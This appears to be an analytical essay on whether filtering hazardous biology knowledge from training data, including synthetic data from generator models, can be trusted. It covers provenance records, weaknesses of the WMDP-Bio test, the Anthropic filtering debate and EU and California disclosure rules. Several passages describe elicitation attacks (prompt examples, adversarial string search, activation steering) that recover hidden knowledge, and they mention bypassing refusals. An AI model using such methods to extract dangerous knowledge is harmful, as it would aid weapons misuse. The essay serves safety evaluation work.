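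The developer instead measures what Lark knows. Lark answers 26% of 1,076 fill-in questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Chance could move a score on a test of this length by about 2.6 points either way, so Lark's true level might be as high as 28.6%. If a comparable unfiltered model scores 45%, Lark appears to pass, since its margin over guessing is at most about a fifth of that model's.

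But Lark has also had refusal training, which might be lowering its biology score. The testers briefly retrain a copy on harmless questions in the same format, and the copy's biology score rises to 34%. The same retraining raises the score of a model trained only on filtered human writing from 25% to 26%. The harmless questions couldn't have taught Lark the biology, so the knowledge was probably already in the model and the first test didn't detect it. The measurement claim fails too, and given the provenance records, the distillation seems to be the first thing to investigate.

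### When the origin of the data is unknown

Customers of a closed commercial generator can't fully support a provenance claim about its text, because they can't inspect its training data. A public statement that the generator's developer filtered that data isn't enough. O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements from frontier developers in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how it had done so, how much it had removed, or how it had checked the result. A customer who trained on the generator's output without permission also has a reason to omit the generator from the provenance claim.

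Developers may lose the record of which model wrote which document when they download collections from public repositories, merge them and remove duplicates. Web crawls also contain unlabeled model-written pages. It is safest to assume that an unfiltered generator wrote any text of unknown origin. The developer can then filter that text and measure the filter's recall on each format it contains. Developers cannot do this for the weights of a base model whose training history is incompletely recorded.

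Even a complete list shows only what the new model could have learned from other models. It can also gain skills from reinforcement learning or harmless text, so a developer worried about those skills needs to test the finished model.

### When the tests are weak

WMDP-Bio, the usual test of proxy knowledge for biological threats, is poor evidence on its own. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%. A model that knows no biology could learn this shortcut, so a score well above the 25% expected from guessing doesn't prove that knowledge remains. The shortcut also makes filtered and unfiltered models harder to tell apart, because both can use it. A developer who reports only the original score, and not scores on the team's stricter versions of the test, gives readers little evidence of what the model knows.

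WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge. It doesn't measure the ability to read images, use software tools or recover from failed experiments, which an actual attack could also require. The test is also closely matched to the filter in the Deep Ignorance experiments, because the researchers built their blocklist from papers that the test's developers had collected. A low score therefore shows that the filter removed the subjects it was designed to remove, but it provides much less evidence about dangerous subjects that the collection left out.

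A low score may also mean that the testers did not bring out what the model knew, which is called poor elicitation. To reduce this risk, O'Brien and colleagues tried several kinds of attack. They put 16 worked examples in the prompt, searched for strings of text that would push the model towards correct answers, and adjusted the model's activations directly. The last method used 64 rounds of optimization on 32 questions held out from the test. It was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on fill-in questions, so the researchers suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple choice.

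Attacks that try to elicit filtered knowledge give only a lower bound on what a model might do in the worst case. If an attack elicits the knowledge, the claim that the model lacks it is wrong. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A developer can make a failed attack more informative by running it on a model known to hide the same knowledge, such as one that has undergone unlearning. If the attack recovers the knowledge from that model but not from the filtered model, there is more reason to think the filtered model lacks it.

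### Is provenance redundant if measurement is good?

The public's concern is whether the model can help an attacker, and a perfect test would show this regardless of the training data. On this view, a long list of the models that generated its synthetic data is unnecessary. Even perfect records can't show that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge, since it might have inferred what the filter removed.

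The argument would be right if the tests were nearly perfect. To see why it is weaker with ordinary tests, suppose that a model with undocumented generators has a 40% chance of having regained the knowledge, and that the test misses such a leak 20% of the time and passes 95% of clean models. If the model passes, the chance that it has the knowledge anyway is

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 12%.

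If good provenance had reduced the initial chance to 5%, passing the same test would leave only about a 1% chance. If the test missed just 1% of leaks, the remaining chance would be below 1% with or without good provenance, so provenance would add little. These figures are invented, but they show that provenance helps most when tests are unreliable, as they are now.

Provenance has two other advantages. A filter can cover subjects that are too dangerous to put in a public test or that the test's designers did not think of. A developer can also examine a generator before spending months training on its output. This early check matters for open-weight models because the developer can't recall the copies if a better test reveals a leak after release.

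Test results should still count for more than records when the two conflict. If a model demonstrates the hazardous knowledge in a test, good records do not outweigh that result. A model that repeatedly fails to show the knowledge under strong elicitation may be acceptable even if its records have a gap. A developer with neither good records nor strong tests has shown only that it ran a filter.

### Does filtering matter once models can search and reason?

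In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided that filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. This is consistent with the modest drop in test scores that Anthropic's researchers had published the year before. Wei acknowledged that filtering was appealing because, if a model knew little about a dangerous subject, the company would not have to worry about users getting around its refusals or thieves stealing the weights.

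Wei thought effective filtering would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models did their own research with tools instead of relying on what they had learned. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen requests and answers, which it can update when new attacks appear.

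This objection challenges the fourth premise, that a model without the knowledge gives an attacker little help. If a model can look up what it doesn't know, it matters less whether a generator taught it the same thing. In a stronger version of the argument, a company needs some safeguard to stop its model from finding and using dangerous material online. If that safeguard works, it should also stop the model from using dangerous knowledge in its weights, so filtering would add nothing.

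Kyle O'Brien replied that Wei's account left out much of what outsiders would need to judge it, including how elaborate the filter was, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks. Wei also did not make clear which conclusions came from experiments and which were extrapolations. Anthropic's experience with large models still deserves some weight, because the public evidence in favor of filtering comes from much smaller ones. O'Brien has since become more doubtful about relying on filtering for open-weight models.

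Filtering is more worthwhile for models with open weights, because other safeguards can make it unnecessary only where they exist. A downloaded model runs without the developer's screening, so missing knowledge may be one of the few protections left. Filtering is still not sufficient, because users can also connect the model to a search engine.

Even if search makes it less useful to filter web pages, it may still be worth filtering synthetic text. A search tool finds only published material that it can reach, and the model must recognize which sources to trust. Search could find many of the pages that a filter removes from a web crawl, since they came from the web. But an unfiltered generator may add information that is harder to find. A reasoning trace can spell out steps that published papers skip, and a synthetic textbook can bring together facts from sources that nobody had connected.

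Reasoning raises a similar problem for the third premise, because people worked out all of this knowledge once and a sufficiently capable model could in principle do so again. However, people worked it out partly by running experiments, so filtering is likely to keep out exact quantities and conditions for longer than general principles.

A developer can test how much these objections matter for a particular model by giving filtered and unfiltered versions the same search tools and documents, then comparing them on realistic tasks. Any advantage for the unfiltered version is a rough measure of what filtering achieves. If there is none, filtering offers no protection against an attacker with those tools, however good the data's provenance. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data was partly such a test. The models could read the source code and a hint, and most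 of the ability survived the filtering.

### What the rules require

The European Union and California both require developers to disclose information about their training data, but mainly for reasons other than weapons risk. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of any general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary is meant, among other things, to help copyright holders enforce their rights and to help people understand how companies have used their data. It must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, and the requirement applies to open-source models too.

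The template has a section on synthetic data, including data for distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. Developers must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated the data and link to that model's summary where one is available. For other generators, including their own unreleased models, they must give some information about the model. This includes a general description of its training data, but only if they know it and only as far as people need it to exercise their legal rights. A reader could follow these links from the invented model Lark to Wren, and from Wren to Finch. The reader might find no summary for a model from before August 2025, because its developer has until August 2027 to publish one.

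There are other gaps. Synthetic datasets that are already public go in the section on public datasets, where developers must name the large ones but not the models that wrote them. A dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. The synthetic-data section also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". The examples given are depth maps and text descriptions of images, but a developer might argue that rewriting web pages also counts.

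Developers must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Virology papers are normally legal, so a developer could complete the summary without mentioning a filter for hazardous biology. The template also doesn't require developers to state whether they filtered a generator's output, or what the filter's recall was.

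The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it keep detailed records of each model, and can use the accompanying *Model Documentation Form* to do so. The form covers the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data", how the developer processed the data, and how it detected unsuitable sources. But the details about these models and methods go only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. A company that builds a product on the model receives just the general account of data processing. Open-source models are exempt from these records unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models.

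For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closer to requiring a full safety argument. It lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard, but its example is filtering out data that might teach undesirable behavior, not hazardous knowledge. How robust safeguards must be against attacks such as fine-tuning depends on how the developer plans to release the model. Before release, the developer must send the AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk, describes the limits of each safeguard and identifies foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

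The report must also explain how testers elicited the model's abilities, and the developer must allow a safety margin in case the testers missed something. Independent evaluators should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which would help them distinguish missing knowledge from refusals. These requirements largely match the measurement form of the claim. On provenance, the report needs only a high-level account of the training method and data. Reviews of training data, for example for poisoning or tampering, are listed as one optional way to gather information.

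*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (State of California, 2024) requires less. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a summary of their training datasets online. They must disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why, and whether they used synthetic data generation, but they do not have to name the generators. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition fits a rewritten web page better than a textbook that a generator writes from memory, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to disclose the textbook.

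| Rule | Must developers name generators? | Must they describe filtering for hazardous knowledge? | Who receives the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Yes, if on the market, except for public datasets | No, only the removal of illegal content | The public |
| EU documentation form | Yes | Only as part of a general account of data processing | Authorities, on request; companies that build on the model also get the account of data processing, but not the generators' names |
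| EU safety chapter | Not specifically | Yes, if the developer uses it as a safeguard | The AI Office |
| California AB 2013 | No | Only whether and why they cleaned or modified the data | The public |
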